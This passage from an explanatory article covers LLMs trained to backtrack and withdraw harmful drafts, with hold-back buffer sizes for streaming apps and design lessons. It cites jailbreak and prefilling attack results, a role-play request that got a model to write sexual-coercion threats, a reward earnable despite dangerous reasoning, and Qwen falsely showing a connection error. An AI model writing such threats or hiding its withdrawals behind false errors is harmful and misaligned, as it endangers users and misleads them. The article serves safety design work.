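On harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations, models trained this way gave harmful answers in 1 to 2 per cent of cases, compared with 24 to 28 per cent for the ordinary models. Models that learned only from the inserted passages, without the practice stage, gave harmful answers in 14 to 17 per cent. Practice made little difference when an attacker planted harmful text in the middle of an answer. Models with and without it failed in 3 to 7 per cent of those cases, while the ordinary models failed in 68 to 81 per cent. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning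 and mathematics hardly changed.

Sel and colleagues also prevented one trained model from using its backtrack symbols, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1 to 18 per cent. The model had probably been writing objectionable text for about one harmful request in six and then withdrawing it. Users would notice this if the app streamed every token.

### When text is safe to display

The 2024 system removes the draft before returning the finished answer, so a user who waits for the complete text sees only the replacement. If the app streamed every token, the user could read the draft and then watch it disappear, as Bing Chat's users did. To avoid this, an app should display text only once the model can no longer withdraw it.

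A model that can do a full reset may discard its whole answer at any time before the end, so a display that shows only text that will survive has to wait until the answer is finished. At 50 tokens per second, the user would wait 10 seconds for a 500-token answer. The delay that Zhang and colleagues measured is only one second because it is the extra time before the first token that survives, and that token can't be identified until the answer is finished.

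If the software allows only one reset per answer, it can stream the replacement right after the reset. Oddly, refusals that follow a reset would then appear word by word, while ordinary answers would arrive all at once.

The operator could shorten the wait by allowing resets only in the first 50 tokens. The app would hold those tokens back for one second and then stream normally, but the model could no longer withdraw anything it wrote later. The 2026 experiments give some idea of how many more harmful answers this might allow. When Sel and colleagues disabled backtracking only in the middle of answers, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1 to 7 per cent.

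Partial backtracking allows a shorter delay if it has a limit. Suppose the model can remove at most *L* tokens at a time and has written *t* tokens so far. A backtrack can then reach back only to token *t* − *L* + 1. Token *i* is out of reach once

*t* ≥ *i* + *L*,

that is, once the model has written *L* more tokens after it. The server therefore needs a hold-back buffer of *L* tokens. If *L* is 50 and the model writes 50 tokens per second, the display runs one second behind.

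Repeated backtracks can break this rule. Suppose the model has written 200 tokens, the app has displayed the first 150, and the model withdraws the other 50. It then writes ten new tokens and signals another backtrack of 50. The software would have to remove the ten new tokens and 40 that the user has already seen. To prevent this, the software must limit each backtrack to text still in the buffer. The operator must also decide whether the app halts or retracts displayed text if the model signals a longer backtrack.

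Sel and colleagues say that "a small buffer" allows nearly real-time correction in streaming apps, but they set no maximum for X. Another of their measurements helps give a rough estimate of the buffer size. When they rewrote the new method's corrections in BSAFE's format, each needed 79.1 more tokens on average. Most of the extra text was presumably the copy of the withdrawn passage, so a typical passage may have been about 80 tokens long. At 50 tokens per second, an 80-token buffer would delay the display by 1.6 seconds and still be too short for longer passages.

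Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, tested a system that hides the latest 40 tokens in a fixed buffer while a separate classifier checks the answer every 20 tokens. If the classifier flags a problem, the system erases the hidden tokens and has the model write a short self-criticism and continue from there. The classifier triggers each correction, so CARE isn't trained backtracking, but its buffer would work the same way for a model that backtracks by itself.

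Without any intervention, 12.28 per cent of the answers in Hu and colleagues' test were harmful. CARE reduced this to 4.53 per cent with up to five attempts at each correction, while erasing the buffer and trying again reduced it only to 10.06 per cent. The average wait, including corrections, was 57 tokens, or just over a second at 50 tokens per second. Larger buffers reduced the harmful share to about 1 per cent at a wait of 120 tokens, but with a small buffer, allowing more attempts did not reduce it below about 4.5 per cent. Answer quality fell gradually as the system intervened more.

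| Method | What triggers the removal | What disappears | Text to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset token | The model | The whole draft | The whole answer |
| BSAFE | The model | One passage | As much as the longest passage, with no stated limit |
| Backtracking feedback | The model | The last X tokens | As many tokens as the largest X, with no stated limit |
| CARE | A separate classifier | The contents of the buffer | 40 tokens in the main test |

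A model can also correct itself without retracting what it has already written. *SafeRI* (2026) describes training for models that read both images and text. When a risk appears, the model writes a sentence such as "I should stop here" and continues safely. The paper calls this "causal but not retroactive" because it changes the text that follows but not the text already written. An app could stream such an answer without a buffer, but any harmful words written before the correction would stay on the screen.

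### Lessons for designing the app

The failures of deployed chatbots suggest several precautions for an app that uses trained backtracking. Experiments directly support two of them, a hold-back buffer and repeated testing, and one experiment comes close to testing a third, a separate filter. The other precautions are inferences from the failures.

The buffer should be on the operator's server. A buffer in the web page would hide a draft from the screen, but anyone recording the connection could still keep it, as with the five Chinese chatbots that Ablove and colleagues studied. CARE's results show that a buffer can improve safety with a modest increase in waiting time, but the recommendation to put it on the server is an inference from the traffic recordings. Checking an answer only after streaming it is too late, as *NExT-Guard* (2026) also argues, because by then "the safety breach has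 already occurred".

Visible reasoning needs the same protection as the answer. DeepSeek's app once withdrew a response while R1 was still reasoning, after the user could already read some of it. Newer training methods could make this more common. In *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a streaming moderator finds the point where a model's reasoning becomes unsafe, and the model is trained to continue from there to a safe answer. In one test of a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of jailbreak prompts that got a safe answer rose from 48.1 to 91.3 per cent. But the reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can earn it even if its reasoning contains dangerous text. *SecReason* (2026) checks code that a model drafts while reasoning and inserts a warning so that the model repairs the code before delivering it. If the app displays the reasoning, users can read or copy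 the faulty draft before the repair. None of these experiments tests the display, so the need to protect visible reasoning is an inference.

The operator must also decide whether a withdrawn draft stays in the conversation history. When a user asked Bing about a message it had just deleted, Bing replied with an emotional outburst that explained nothing. With trained backtracking, the draft can help the model write the replacement, but after that it may only help a user who asks the model to continue it. A sensible approach would be to replace the draft with a short note once the answer is complete. A test could compare how often requests to continue the draft produce harmful text when it is kept, removed or replaced by a note, but the backtracking papers don't include one.

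Users should get a truthful explanation if displayed text disappears. Qwen first displayed a connection error, although the server had just delivered a complete answer. A better notice would say whether the model or a filter withdrew the text. If the buffer works, nothing disappears, and the user may need only an explanation for a long pause. CARE can also confuse users, because the model's self-criticism becomes part of the displayed answer. They might read "oh I'm sorry, I just realized" without having seen the text it refers to. No one appears to have tested explanatory notices on users, so whether they help is still a guess.

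Developers should run the same prompt many times before concluding that it is safe, because trained backtracking is inconsistent, as the Chinese chatbots' output filters were. When Zhang and colleagues let Llama choose its words partly at random, 2.8 per cent of its answers were unsafe in a single run. Over ten runs, 16 per cent of the requests produced at least one unsafe answer. For the same model trained without resets, the figures were 14.4 and 66 per cent.

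If every request had carried the same 2.8 per cent risk and the runs had been independent, about 25 per cent of requests (1 − 0.972¹⁰) would have failed at least once in ten runs. The observed figure was lower, so the failures were probably concentrated in certain requests. Developers should therefore look at which prompts fail as well as the overall failure rate.

An app also needs an independent filter for faults that the model doesn't catch. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the user poses as a film director and asks for a message threatening an actor's career unless she meets his sexual demands. The model wrote the threats and never reset. The AutoDAN results show that the replacement after a reset can be unsafe too. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar setup, in which a safety classifier checks each answer and the model tries again if it is unsafe. But the safety labels came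 from Llama Guard 2, which had also helped to train the model, so the benefit of an independent filter is an inference, though a strong one.

The filter should learn from different examples than the model did. If Llama Guard 2 both selects the training fragments and checks the finished answers, text it misclassifies as safe can get past both the model and the filter. A second filter need not require much training. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a streaming moderator that matches or beats leading ones with only 16 million trainable parameters.

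The filter can also check the text while it is in the buffer. If the model generates 50 tokens per second and the filter runs every 20 tokens, taking half a second per check including network delay, the exposure formula gives at most 20 + 50 × 0.5 = 45 tokens. A 50-token buffer would cover this, so the filter would add no further delay, provided it flags the violation at the first check.
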